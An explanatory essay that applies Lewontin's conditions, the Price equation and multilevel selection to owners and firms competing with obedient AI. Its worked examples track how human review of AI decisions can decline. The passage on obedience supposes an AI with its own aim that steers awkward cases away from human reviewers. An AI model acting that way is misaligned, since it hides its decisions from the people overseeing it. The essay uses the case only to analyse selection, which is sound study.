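# What selection acts on when owners and firms compete with obedient AI: the Price equation and multilevel selection

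## What does it mean for owners of obedient AI to be under selection?

In natural selection, the members of a population that survive and multiply faster come to make up more of it, and they pass on the characteristics that made them faster. Darwin described this process in plants and animals. Later writers applied the same reasoning to molecules, cells, species, customs and business firms, and biologists and philosophers have long argued about which of these selection acts on, a question they call the problem of the units of selection. The problem takes a new form when people and organisations compete with the help of artificial intelligence.

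Suppose every AI system were obedient, meaning that it did what its owner intended and had no conflicting goals of its own. An owner here is the person or body whose instructions the AI carries out, such as a founder, a company or a ministry. (Owners are also called "principals", and obedient AI is also called "intent-aligned".) The owners would still differ in what they wanted, such as profit this year or a hospital for their town, and in how they used AI, such as whether they let it sign contracts unsupervised or had a lawyer read every page. Their resources would grow at different rates, and after enough years the owners whose resources grew faster would control more of the world.

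Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI agents that are each aligned with a different actor can still clash if the actors' interests diverge. They also list selection as a risk factor, including selection of AI agents by the people who deploy them. In the case considered here, selection also acts on the deployers. That distinguishes it from Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition would favour selfish AIs, and from the "gradual disempowerment" argument that people lose influence as institutions need them less.

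### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether selection can operate on something comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents' contribution to later generations correlates with their offspring's. While all three hold, the population evolves. None of the principles refers to genes, and Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would serve as well as biological inheritance.

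Owners vary. Even if they all rented the same AI model, they would give it different instructions and permissions to pursue different aims.

Owners also succeed at different rates, and they can do so without competing for anything scarce. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the bacteria. Likewise, if two owners start with 100 million dollars each, and one's wealth grows by 10 percent a year and the other's by 20, after ten years they hold about 259 million and 619 million. The faster owner has gone from half of their combined wealth to about 70 percent without taking any money from the slower one.

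A difference between competitors can affect their growth in some settings and not in others. Lewontin reports an experiment on RNA molecules in which the ordinary type and a mutant both doubled every minute. When the experimenters added a chemical that inhibits copying, the ordinary type took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. Similarly, keeping careful records might not affect a firm's growth until a regulator starts asking for them.

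It is doubtful whether owners meet the inheritance condition. An owner's "offspring" is mostly the same owner at a later date, or whoever takes over, so the condition requires owners or their successors to stay somewhat like themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives a simple definition of heritability as the slope of a line that predicts offspring's traits from their parents' traits. Suppose some firms have human staff review ten percentage points more of their decisions than the average firm does. If those firms are on average five points above the average a year later, the slope is 0.5. If the slope were zero, fast growth would have no lasting effect on how firms behave, because this year's fastest-growing firms would be no more likely than others to behave next year in the ways that made them grow.

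Obedient AI could raise or lower this slope. A firm that expands by running more copies of one AI configuration (a model together with its instructions, tools and permissions) can reproduce its methods exactly, whereas new employees learn a firm's methods imperfectly. Hammond and colleagues treat easy duplication as a basic fact about software-based AI. But a rival that obtains the configuration can also run it exactly, and then the method no longer distinguishes the original firm. The effect on the slope will therefore depend largely on how well firms keep their configurations secret.

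Lewontin's principles are a rough checklist. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that standard verbal summaries of this kind face counterexamples and do not map neatly onto formal models. If owners meet the principles, it is reasonable to look for selection among them, but the checklist doesn't measure how strong that selection is.

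### Birth, death and fitness

Biologists measure success by counting offspring. This works well for fruit flies, but in some other organisms it is unclear what counts as an offspring. Godfrey-Smith (2014), in *Philosophy of Biology*, gives the example of quaking aspen, in which hundreds or thousands of what look like separate trees can grow from older ones. Each new trunk could be counted as an offspring or as growth of the same tree. Similarly, when a supermarket chain opens another shop, the shop could be counted as the chain's offspring or as growth of the same chain.

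One solution is to count resources instead of competitors. Fitness will therefore mean the factor by which the resources a competitor controls grow over a period. A firm that controls 50 million dollars in January and 60 million in December has a fitness of 1.2, whether it opened ten small branches or enlarged one. This definition requires someone to decide what counts as a resource. An owner who gains computing power while losing money has a fitness above 1 if we count computing power and below 1 if we count money.

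Reinvestment plays the role of birth, because an owner that puts its profits into capacity has more capacity the next year to earn and reinvest with. Bankruptcy is the closest equivalent of death, but creditors sell the machines and other firms hire the staff, so it mainly ends their combination in one firm. Acquisition is harder to match to birth or death. The buyer gains control of the target's resources at once, and the target's fitness as a separate competitor drops to zero, but its methods may survive inside the buyer and its shareholders may end up richer.

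Succession barely changes fitness, because an heir, a new chief executive or an incoming government takes over the same resources. The successor may want something quite different done with them, and an obedient AI will carry out the new wishes at once and without resistance.

### Selection and luck

Two freight brokers, Alder and Birch, use AI systems to quote prices to customers. Staff at Alder review 40 percent of the quotes, and staff at Birch review 10 percent. That percentage is a trait, meaning any measurable feature of a competitor. If Birch grows faster because its quotes go out sooner, selection is lowering the industry's average review percentage, weighted by each broker's resources. If Birch grows faster because a flood closed Alder's warehouse, the average also falls, but by chance. Biologists call such chance changes drift, and Suárez and Lloyd's *Units of Selection* lists genetic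 drift among the evolutionary factors distinct from natural selection.

Luck matters most when there are few competitors. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each broker's fitness for the year at either 1.0 or 1.2, so review makes no difference. With one high-review broker and one low-review broker, the gap between their fitness values has a standard deviation of about 0.14. With 500 brokers of each kind, the gap between the two groups' averages has a standard deviation of about 0.006. A retail market may look like the second case. A contest among a few AI developers or great powers looks more like the first, so a cautious competitor falling behind is weak evidence that caution held it back.

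A group is a set of competitors whose growth depends partly on one another, such as brokers in one port who share a customer database. A trait that succeeds inside a group may harm the group. Lewontin describes a mutant in the mould *Aspergillus* that suppresses its normal counterpart inside the cell, but moulds that carry only the mutant die. Similarly, a sales team that wins every budget fight can slowly ruin its company.

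### Replicators and interactors

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that selection ultimately concerns replicators, which he later defined as anything "of which copies are made". Good replicators last a long time and make many accurate copies. Genes do all of this, but an animal's particular combination of genes breaks up every time it reproduces sexually. Dawkins called the animal a "vehicle" for its genes, and came to think the theory did not need vehicles. His critics, among them the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, replied that selection never acts on a gene by itself, because a predator catches the whole animal.

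The philosopher David Hull saw that the two sides were describing different roles. In his account (set out in Godfrey-Smith, 2000, *The Replicator in Retrospect*), a replicator passes on its structure largely intact, and an interactor meets its environment as a cohesive whole, so that some replicators spread more than others. When soot darkened English woodland and dark moths became common, the genes for colour were the replicators and the moths were the interactors. The dispute over which matters more continued, and Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, hold that interactors are the causal unit of selection.

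In *The firm as an interactor*, the economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) borrow this distinction, treating habits and routines as replicators and arguing for regarding firms, and similarly cohesive organisations, as interactors. Birch's rule for pricing a shipment is a replicator in this sense because an employee can carry it to her next job, while Birch is an interactor because a bad season hurts its credit, reputation and payroll together.

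The weak point is the word "copy". If anything that recurs through some causal process counts as a replicator, then human thumbs count, as Godfrey-Smith observes. Selection also doesn't need exact copying, since positive heritability can be enough. Dawkins proposed a cultural replicator, the "meme", but admitted he was unsure how accurately memes copy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have since largely abandoned the memetic approach. A saved AI configuration is a clearer case of copying than a tune or a fashion, because a second machine can run it unchanged.

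### Lloyd's four questions

Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of biology, found that Hull's two roles were not enough to clear up disputes about the "unit of selection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) describes how she separated four questions that people ask using that phrase. Hull's roles cover two of them, what interacts with the environment and what passes on its structure. Lloyd also asked what acquires adaptations and what benefits in the long run.

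In the looser sense, an adaptation is any trait that selection has made common, such as the moths' dark colour, even though some moths had always been dark. In the stricter engineering sense, selection must have built up something outside the original range, as it did with the specialised beaks of Darwin's finches. If the average broker reviews fewer quotes because brokers like Birch have grown, that is an adaptation only in the looser sense. A dispatch system built up over twenty years of competition, in which each improvement survived because the firms that had it did better, would be an adaptation in the stricter sense.

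An adaptation can belong to something other than its carrier. Suárez and Lloyd give the example of the honeybee's sting, which is an adaptation of the colony because it protects the colony but kills the bee that uses it. Lloyd also warns that being an interactor does not imply having adaptations. For example, one country's firms may outgrow another's for years without the country acquiring any mechanism for national growth.

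The question about long-run benefit is the least well founded. For Dawkins, the beneficiaries are always the replicators. Godfrey-Smith doubts that there is any further fact about the "ultimate beneficiary" once we have said which things a process helped to survive and multiply. Suárez and Lloyd themselves work with only three roles. Owners complicate the question further because people have aims and can benefit in the everyday sense. A philanthropist who gives away her fortune has a fitness close to zero but may have got exactly what she wanted.

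Suárez and Lloyd name Godfrey-Smith and Samir Okasha as philosophers who reject Lloyd's separation of questions. On their view there is only one question, and its answer is the entities that make up the evolving population at a given level. An advantage of this view is that anyone who holds it must say which population they mean. For owners of AI, though, Lloyd's separation seems the better starting point, because what competes for customers is so often different from what spreads by copying.

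### Six candidates

An individual owner is a person who controls resources and uses them to direct AI. A firm is an organisation that holds resources in common and outlasts its staff. A coalition is a set of owners who pool resources or coordinate while remaining separate. A nation is a state together with the people and firms under its laws. A strategy is a way of acting that owners can copy from one another. An AI configuration is the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that carries out the work.

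They are easy to confuse because one success can involve all six. Consider a third broker, Corran, with 5 percent of a market whose total size stays fixed. A larger rival, Dunmore, has 20 percent. Dunmore's strategy is to have its AI answer every request within seconds and to accept the occasional loss on a bad quote. Corran copies the strategy, rents the same model from the same developer and sets it up identically. No other broker in the market uses the strategy or the model. Two years later, Corran and Dunmore each have 15 percent. Corran's founder owned the whole firm at the start but sold two thirds of it to pay for the expansion. Corran and Dunmore are the only two members of a data-sharing alliance. Their combined share rose from 25 to 30 percent, and the customers they gained came from brokers abroad.

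| Candidate | Market share before | Market share after | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corran's founder (her stake) | 5% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Corran | 5% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Dunmore | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| The alliance | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| The home nation's brokers | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |
| The quick-answer strategy | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| The AI configuration | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |

A newspaper would report that Corran won, but its founder's stake is worth the same as before and she has lost control of the company. The market share of firms using the strategy of answering quickly grew by half, while the firm that invented it lost a quarter of its share. The strategy and the AI configuration have identical rows in the table, so we cannot tell from market shares alone whether quick answers or this particular model brought in the customers.

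The strategy's growth also has two sources. Its share rose from 20 to 25 percent on the day Corran copied it, before any customers had moved, and then from 25 to 30 percent as customers switched. Someone who counts strategies will call the first step reproduction, while someone who counts firms will say that one firm changed its strategy and none grew that day.

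## How does the Price equation separate selection from change inside the competitors?

The quick-answer strategy gained ground first because Corran copied it and then because customers switched to the brokers that used it. The Price equation separates these two kinds of change in an average. The transmission term covers changes within competitors, such as Corran's copying, and the selection term covers the effect of competitors growing at different rates, as happened when customers switched. The two terms add up exactly to the total change.

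George Price derived the Price equation in London while studying how natural selection could favour helping one's relatives. It first appeared in *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970), a short paper on changes in gene frequency. His 1972 paper, *Extension of Covariance Selection Mathematics*, gave a version that "applies not only to genetical selection but to selection in general", and extended it to groups. Robertson and Li had published similar formulas for the effect of selection before Price, as the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank recounts in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012).

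Price wanted a theory of selection that would apply to any subject. In a manuscript published after his death, Price (1995) wrote that he hoped his concept of selection would help "selection theory" as much as Hartley's concept of information had helped Shannon's theory of communication.

### Deriving the equation

The calculation needs two snapshots of the competitors, and a record of which resources in the later snapshot come from which competitor in the earlier one. For each owner i, write:

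- qᵢ for its share of all resources at the start
- zᵢ for its trait, such as the percentage of decisions that humans review
- wᵢ for its fitness, the factor by which its resources grow

The mean trait z̄ is the sum of qᵢzᵢ over all owners, so an owner with half the computing power has half the weight in the average. The mean fitness w̄ is the sum of qᵢwᵢ, which is the factor by which total resources grow. At the end of the period, the share of resources that comes from owner i is q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄, and z′ᵢ is the average trait that goes with those resources.

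Suppose an owner dies and leaves equal halves to two children, one of whom reviews 60 percent of decisions and the other 40 percent. Both halves come from the original owner, so z′ᵢ is the average, 50 percent.

The change in the mean trait is the later mean minus the earlier one:

Δz̄ = Σ q′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ

Now add and subtract Σ q′ᵢzᵢ, the average that would have resulted if the owners had grown as they did but kept their old traits. Writing Δzᵢ for z′ᵢ − zᵢ, this gives:

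Δz̄ = Σ (q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σ q′ᵢΔzᵢ

In the sum on the left, only the shares change. In the sum on the right, only the traits do. The rest is a matter of notation. Replacing q′ᵢ with qᵢwᵢ/w̄ turns the left-hand sum into a covariance:

Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)zᵢ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄)/w̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄

The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. It is positive if owners with more of the trait tend to grow faster, and negative if they tend to grow more slowly. The same replacement turns the right-hand sum into an average:

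Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ/w̄ = E(wΔz)/w̄

E stands for an average that uses the starting shares as weights. Multiplying everything by w̄ gives the usual form of the Price equation:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Dividing each part on the right by w̄ gives the selection term and the transmission term in the units of the trait itself.

The derivation does not depend on why an owner grew or changed, so the equation holds for any two snapshots. But it does not by itself identify causes or predict the next period, and *The general version of Hamilton's rule* notes that the equation's usefulness for theory is disputed.

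### Three owners of computing power

Three companies, Elwood, Farrow and Grange, own all the computing power in a market.

| Owner | Share at start | Decisions reviewed | Growth factor | Share at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elwood | 50% | 60% | 1.0 | 41.7% |
| Farrow | 30% | 40% | 1.2 | 30.0% |
| Grange | 20% | 10% | 1.7 | 28.3% |

At the start, the average reviewed share is 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 44 percent. Mean fitness is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 1.7 = 1.2.

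The covariance is the sum of each owner's distance from the average trait times its distance from the average fitness, weighted by its starting share. Elwood reviews 16 points more than average and its growth factor is 0.2 below average, so it contributes 0.5 × 16 × (−0.2) = −1.6. Farrow grows at the average rate, so it contributes nothing. Grange reviews 34 points less than average and its growth factor is 0.5 above average, so it contributes 0.2 × (−34) × 0.5 = −3.4. The covariance is therefore −5, and dividing it by the average fitness of 1.2 gives −4.17. The average reviewed share falls from 44 percent to 39.8 percent even though every company reviews the same percentage as before.

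Suppose Elwood also cuts its own reviewed share from 60 percent to 50. Then E(wΔz) is 0.5 × 1.0 × (−10) = −5, which happens to equal the covariance. The average falls to 35.7 percent, and each term accounts for half the fall.

The more an owner grows, the more its own changes affect the average. Elwood's ten-point cut lowers the average by 4.17 points. If Grange stopped reviewing altogether, also a ten-point cut, the average would fall by 2.83 points. Starting shares alone would give 5 points for Elwood and 2 for Grange. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, similarly notes that a parent that reproduces little adds little to the average transmission bias.

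### What enters the transmission term

In *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, Andersen calls the second term the "innovation effect" for a population of firms. His main example uses productivity as the trait and each firm's share of the industry's capital as its weight. The effect then includes imitation and learning as well as innovation in the ordinary sense, and it can be negative if firms forget what they knew.

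Frank stresses that the term for change inside the competitors covers every influence that selection leaves out, even a lightning strike. If the trait is how much review an owner does, the owner might do less after learning that its reviewers almost never find a mistake. It might copy a rival, although someone who counts strategies instead of owners would call that copying selection. An heir might be more nervous than the founder was, or the founder might stop caring about growth and start caring about her reputation.

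Ageing is also a change inside the competitors. Andersen takes up the economist Alfred Marshall's comparison of firms to the trees of a forest. After a storm has cleared a forest, its trees become more productive each year because they are all young and growing. Andersen warns against mistaking this for evolution. Something similar could happen if many owners adopted AI in the same year and all watched it closely at first. The average reviewed share would fall as they relaxed, even if each owner followed the same plan from the beginning.

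Frank (2011) observes that transmission often works against selection. Suppose Grange makes an expensive mistake and raises its reviewed share from 10 to 25 percent, while Elwood's and Farrow's shares stay the same. The transmission term is then 0.2 × 1.7 × 15 / 1.2 = +4.25 points, and the selection term is −4.17. The average ends at 44.1 percent, almost where it began, so someone who followed only the average would conclude that little had happened.

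Perfect obedience removes one source of change in the transmission term. Suppose Elwood's directors want humans to review 60 percent of decisions, but its AI has an aim of its own and steers awkward cases away from the reviewers, so the true figure falls to 50 percent. That fall would enter the transmission term even though no person chose it. An obedient AI would keep sending 60 percent of decisions to the reviewers as long as the directors wanted.

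But the directors' wishes can change even when the AI is obedient. The directors may lose patience with reviewing, or sell the company to someone who never thought reviewing was useful. Obedience could even make the transmission term larger, because an obedient AI acts on new wishes faster than most employees would.

A trait can also change while the owner's wishes stay the same. Suppose Elwood tells its AI to send reviewers as many decisions as they can read. They can read 600 a day, and the AI makes 1,000, so they review 60 percent. If the AI starts making 1,200 a day, the share reviewed drops to 50 percent, even though the AI has followed its instruction perfectly and Elwood has not decided to review less.

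### Another way to divide the change

The derivation used the average that new shares and old traits would have produced. It could have used old shares and new traits instead, which leads to a different version:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz)

If Elwood again cuts its reviewed share to 50 percent, the total fall is still 8.33 points, but selection now accounts for 3.33 of them and transmission for 5. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers this version because fitness appears only in the covariance, so the other term describes transmission alone. Frank thinks both versions are useful. He imagines a population in which very sick individuals would pass on a distorted trait if they reproduced, but they never reproduce. A similar case is an owner that abandons all review in the months before it goes bankrupt. E(Δz) counts its change in full, while E(wΔz) leaves it out because its fitness is zero.

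The standard version seems more useful for studying what happens to resources, since a bankrupt owner's habits no longer direct any resources. But a claim that selection accounts for half of a change means little unless we know which version it refers to.

The alternative version is more closely connected to heritability. Under some minor assumptions, Cov(w, z′) equals Cov(w, z) multiplied by the heritability slope. If each of the three companies moves halfway towards the original average of 44 percent, Elwood ends at 52, Farrow at 42 and Grange at 27, and the slope is 0.5. The average reviewed share then falls to 41.9 percent, which is half the fall that selection would have produced if the companies had kept their traits. Animal breeders use the same rule, the breeder's equation, in which the response to selection equals the strength of selection times heritability. In the standard version,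 the selection term is still −4.17, and a transmission term of +2.08 cancels half of it.

### The replicator equation

If no owner changes its trait, the transmission term is zero and only the covariance is left. Now let the trait be whether a unit of resources belongs to owner i, with a value of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of this trait is simply owner i's share, and the Price equation becomes:

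Δqᵢ = qᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)/w̄

This is the replicator equation for separate periods. If growth is continuous and owner i grows at rate rᵢ, its share changes at rate qᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average growth rate. In both cases, an owner gains share only by growing faster than average.

In the three-company example, mean fitness is 1.2 in the first period. If each company keeps its growth factor, mean fitness rises to 1.258 in the second, because Grange now has more weight. Farrow kept its share in the first period but begins to lose share in the second, although its growth factor is the same. The rise of 0.058 in mean fitness equals the variance in fitness, 0.07, divided by the first period's mean. The geneticist R. A. Fisher called the general principle the fundamental theorem of natural selection, and Andersen derives it from the Price equation by making fitness the trait.

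After ten periods at these rates, Grange would hold 94 percent of the computing power and the average reviewed share would be about 12 percent. Selection alone could never bring the average below Grange's own share of 10 percent, because it only shifts computing power among existing owners, and none of them reviews less than Grange. The average could fall below that only if an existing owner began reviewing less than 10 percent or a new owner who did so arrived.

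Growth factors are unlikely to stay constant for that long. Andersen recommends the Price equation mainly for short periods, because selection pressures change as populations grow and their surroundings respond. In his example, a model of competing firms by the economists Nelson and Winter, firms with a large market share hold back investment to protect their profits, so selection weakens as the industry becomes more concentrated. Grange might also hold back investment well before it reached 94 percent.

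### Owners that leave, merge or arrive

An owner whose resources disappear has a fitness of zero and no weight in the later average, so its departure enters the selection term. If a fire destroyed everything Elwood owned, Farrow would end with 51.4 percent of the remaining computing power and Grange with 48.6 percent. The average reviewed share would fall to 25.4 percent. The whole fall would count as selection, even though Elwood's reviewing did not cause the fire.

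Somebody else usually takes over the resources, and the accounting then depends on whether we follow the companies or the machines. Suppose Farrow buys Elwood at the end of the period and applies its own rule to everything, so that humans review 40 percent of decisions in both businesses. The average falls from 44 percent to 31.5. If we follow the companies, Elwood's fitness is zero, Farrow's is 2.87, and selection accounts for all 12.5 points. If we follow the machines, Elwood's computing power is still there but under a different rule, so selection accounts for 4.17 points and transmission for 8.33.

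Price's method can follow either the companies or the machines, since the analyst decides which later things descend from which earlier ones. Following the companies makes more sense for a study of who ends up in control, though a study of how people use the machines might follow the machines instead. In an industry with many takeovers, the choice could determine whether selection or transmission appears to dominate.

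A merger gives the new company more than one parent. The usual solution is to credit each parent with part of the offspring. If Elwood and Farrow merge into a company that reviews 45 percent of decisions, we can credit each with the computing power that it brought. The review rate then falls from 60 percent to 45 in Elwood's part and rises from 40 percent to 45 in Farrow's. The selection term is still −4.17 points, and the transmission term is −4.75.

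Entrants are harder to handle, because in Price's formulation everything in the later snapshot must descend from something in the earlier one. A new company that Grange funds and controls descends from Grange, so its resources can count as Grange's growth. But a government that builds its first data centre with tax money doesn't descend from any of the three companies.

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, solve this by recording the links between each ancestor and each descendant. A descendant may have one link, several or none, so the method also covers migrants from outside the population. The original Price equation is a special case. Frank gives a simpler version for descendants without ancestors. If newcomers hold a fraction p of the later resources and have an average trait of z*, then:

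Δz̄ = (1 − p) × (selection term + transmission term) + p × (z* − z̄)

Suppose the government's data centre ends the period with 10 percent of all computing power, and its operators review 5 percent of decisions. Elwood has again cut its reviewed share to 50 percent. Selection and transmission among the three companies now contribute −3.75 points each, because the companies together hold only 90 percent of the total. Entry contributes 0.1 × (5 − 44) = −3.9 points. The average falls to 32.6 percent, and entry accounts for more of the fall than either selection or transmission, even though the newcomer holds only a tenth of the computing power.

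Departures can also have their own term. Frank describes how the ecologists Fox and Kerr compared two sites by separating the effects of species found at only one site from those of species found at both. The same approach would separate the effect of Elwood's fire from ordinary differences in growth between surviving companies.

### Frank's extension to learning algorithms

Price's hope for a general theory has taken him well beyond biology. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that natural selection and many methods of machine learning have the same mathematical form. He writes it as:

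Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is the set of numbers the process adjusts, such as the average traits of a population or the internal settings of a neural network. The force f is the slope of performance, or how much performance improves as θ changes. The metric M determines how far a given force moves θ in each direction. The bias b covers changes in θ that f does not directly cause, and ξ is random noise.

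The selection term equals a slope, called the force, times a variance, called the metric. Among the three companies, each extra percentage point of review goes with fitness that is lower by about 1.145 percent of the average, so the force is −0.01145. The metric is the variance of the reviewed share, 364. Their product is −4.17, which matches the selection term. If the companies had all reviewed nearly the same percentage, the same slope would have moved the average very little, because the variance would have been small. The transmission term is called the bias.

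Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, is the easiest case to recognise. Suppose someone gives three hypotheses probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the new evidence is 1.2 times as likely under the second as under the first, and 1.7 times as likely under the third as under the first. The revised probabilities are 41.7, 30 and 28.3 percent. These match the final shares of Elwood, Farrow and Grange because the arithmetic is the same.

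Most methods for training neural networks adjust one set of numbers rather than changing the shares of competing sets. Frank connects the two by imagining a population whose members become increasingly alike, until the slope across the population becomes the slope at a single point. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves along that slope with a fixed metric. Newton's method adjusts each step for how sharply the slope changes. Adam, a widely used training method, adds momentum from earlier steps, which Frank counts as bias, and rescales each number's step separately.

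Frank says that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It is therefore not evidence that competition among owners finds good policies the way training can find a good network. The people who train a network choose what counts as performance, whereas performance in the competition among owners is growth.

A company might try small changes to its review policy and keep moving in whichever direction made it grow faster, which is roughly what gradient methods do, but inside a single competitor. If heavy review slows growth, companies that learn this way will review less over time, and the transmission term will push the average level of review in the same direction as selection.

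## How does the equation separate change within firms from change between firms?

The parts of a company, such as its teams, compete with one another. If the teams that review the fewest decisions win the largest budgets, the company will review less even if no team changes its habits. When the competitors in the Price equation are whole companies, this change is included in the transmission term, along with every other change inside a company. The multilevel form applies the equation again to the parts of each company, giving selection inside companies its own term.

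### Applying the equation inside each firm

Let Zⱼ be the average trait in firm j, and let Wⱼ be the firm's fitness. With firms as the competitors, the Price equation is:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(WΔZ)

The last part contains ΔZⱼ, the change in each firm's average. That average is taken over the firm's own units, so the Price equation applies to it as well:

WⱼΔZⱼ = Covⱼ(w, z) + Eⱼ(wΔz)

The subscript j means that the covariance and the average cover only the units of firm j, each with a weight equal to its share of that firm's resources. Substituting this into the equation for firms gives:

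w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Covⱼ(w, z)] + E[Eⱼ(wΔz)]

Cov(W, Z) is the between-group term. E[Covⱼ(w, z)], the within-group term, is the average of the covariances inside the firms, with each firm weighted by its starting share of resources. The remaining term, the transmission term, now covers only changes inside individual units.

Price took this step in his 1972 paper. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, formally defines group selection as the between-group covariance. Group selection in this sense is not an extra force on top of ordinary selection. If we ignored the firms and treated all their units as one population, the selection term would equal the sum of the between-group and within-group terms. *Price's equation made clear* describes this as drawing group selection out of the basic equation instead of adding it in.

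### Cautious and incautious units in two firms

Two insurers, Ingram and Jessop, each have 100 AI-run units that handle claims. Each unit has a manager and an obedient AI. Some units are cautious, meaning that the manager tells the AI to check every claim against the firm's shared customer file and correct any mistakes in the file. Checking slows a unit down, but an accurate file helps every unit in the firm.

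Suppose a unit's growth factor is 1 + p − 0.2z, where p is the cautious share of the firm's units and z is 1 for a cautious unit and 0 for any other. Models of altruism commonly have this form. For example, *How to Measure Group Selection in Real-world Populations* (Powers, Heys and Watson, 2012) simulates bacteria that all benefit from a higher share of cooperators nearby, though cooperating reduces a bacterium's own growth.

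| | Ingram | Jessop | Both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious units at start | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other units at start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Growth factor of cautious units | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.48 |
| Growth factor of other units | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| Cautious units at end | 128 | 20 | 148 |
| Other units at end | 36 | 96 | 132 |
| Cautious share at start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Cautious share at end | 78.0% | 17.2% | 52.9% |

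Cautious units grow more slowly than the other units in both firms, so the cautious share falls within each firm. But across both firms combined, it rises from 50 percent to 52.9 percent.

Ingram grows by a factor of 1.64 and Jessop by 1.16, so mean fitness is 1.4. Ingram's cautious share is 0.3 above average and its fitness is 0.24 above. Jessop is below average by the same amounts, so the between-group term is 0.3 × 0.24 = +0.072. Inside each firm, being cautious lowers a unit's growth factor by 0.2, and the variance of the trait is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-group term is −0.2 × 0.16 = −0.032. The two terms add up to +0.040, and dividing by 1.4 gives the rise of 2.9 percentage points in the cautious share.

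No unit changed its instructions, so the transmission term is zero. Suppose instead that at the end of the period, Ingram's managers tell 8 of their 128 cautious units to stop checking. That leaves 140 cautious units out of 280, or half. The transmission term is then −8/200 = −0.040, which cancels the sum of the other two terms.

Counting firms instead of their resources could give a different answer. Gardner repeats an example from Okasha in which two groups each produce twelve offspring, but one group's offspring form four groups of three and the other's form three groups of four. The two groups are equally successful if we count individuals, but the first is more successful if we count groups. Ingram and Jessop each remain one firm throughout, so we would find no selection between them if we counted firms.

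### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, in which a trend appears in every group but reverses in the combined data. Powers and colleagues give a smaller example. Cooperators fall from 33 to 31 percent of one group and from 67 to 62 percent of another, while their overall share rises from 50 to 51 percent.

The reversal happens because Ingram makes up half of all units at the start and about 59 percent at the end. If we gave each firm equal weight at both dates, the average cautious share would fall from 50 percent to 47.6. Powers and colleagues propose using the gap between this kind of equal-weight average and the overall share to detect group selection in bacterial films, where groups have no clear boundaries. They divide the surface into equal squares and compare the average share of cooperators per square with the share overall. If they gave crowded squares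 more weight, the two figures would be identical and the effect would not show up in the data. Sober and Wilson, who wrote an influential defence of group selection, called this mistake the averaging fallacy.

Gardner thinks the comparison with Simpson's paradox is poor. In the classic case, graduate admissions at Berkeley, women were much less likely than men to get in overall. The difference vanished when researchers looked at each department separately, because women tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. Having many female applicants supposedly didn't cause those departments' low admission rates, whereas groups of altruists grow faster because their members are altruists. Gardner is right about the cause, and Ingram does grow faster because its units are cautious. But "Simpson's paradox" refers to a pattern in numbers, and both cases show that pattern.

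*Beyond formal equivalence* (2026) points out that the between-group and within-group terms do not by themselves show the level at which selection acts, and that contextual analysis can divide the same change differently. Contextual analysis is a regression method that separates the effect of a unit's own trait from the effect of the average trait in its firm.

### How much the firms must differ

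Caution spreads in this example only because the two firms' shares of cautious units are so different. If those shares were 60 and 40 percent, the between-group term would be +0.008 and the within-group term −0.048, and the overall share would fall from 50 percent to 47.1. If every unit at Ingram were cautious and none at Jessop were, the within-group term would be zero, and the overall share would rise to 64.3 percent.

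With this growth rule, the between-group term is 0.8 times the variance between firms, and the within-group term is −0.2 times the average variance inside them. Caution therefore spreads if more than a fifth of the total variance is between firms. If two firms of equal size average 50 percent cautious, their shares must be further apart than about 72 and 28 percent for caution to spread.

*Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* reports a similar threshold in microbes. The Price equation gave a negative result for cooperators when they were spread evenly among subgroups. Strong segregation made most subgroups uniform, which raised the between-group covariance and reduced the losses within subgroups. The covariance and the losses balanced at a mean population size of about 1.5. A firm that gives all its units the same AI configuration resembles one of these uniform subgroups,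 because its units have no differences for selection to act on.

The advantage of cautious firms may also be temporary. If Ingram and Jessop keep growing by the same rule, with p updated each period, the overall cautious share peaks at about 60 percent after five periods and is below 50 percent again after eleven. By then Ingram has almost all the units, so selection between firms can raise the cautious share little further, while incautious units keep spreading inside Ingram. Powers and colleagues make the same point about cooperators, which persist at high levels in such models only if groups repeatedly break up and re-form. For firms, this would mean closures, spin-offs and new companies that gather cautious managers again.

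### Firms within nations

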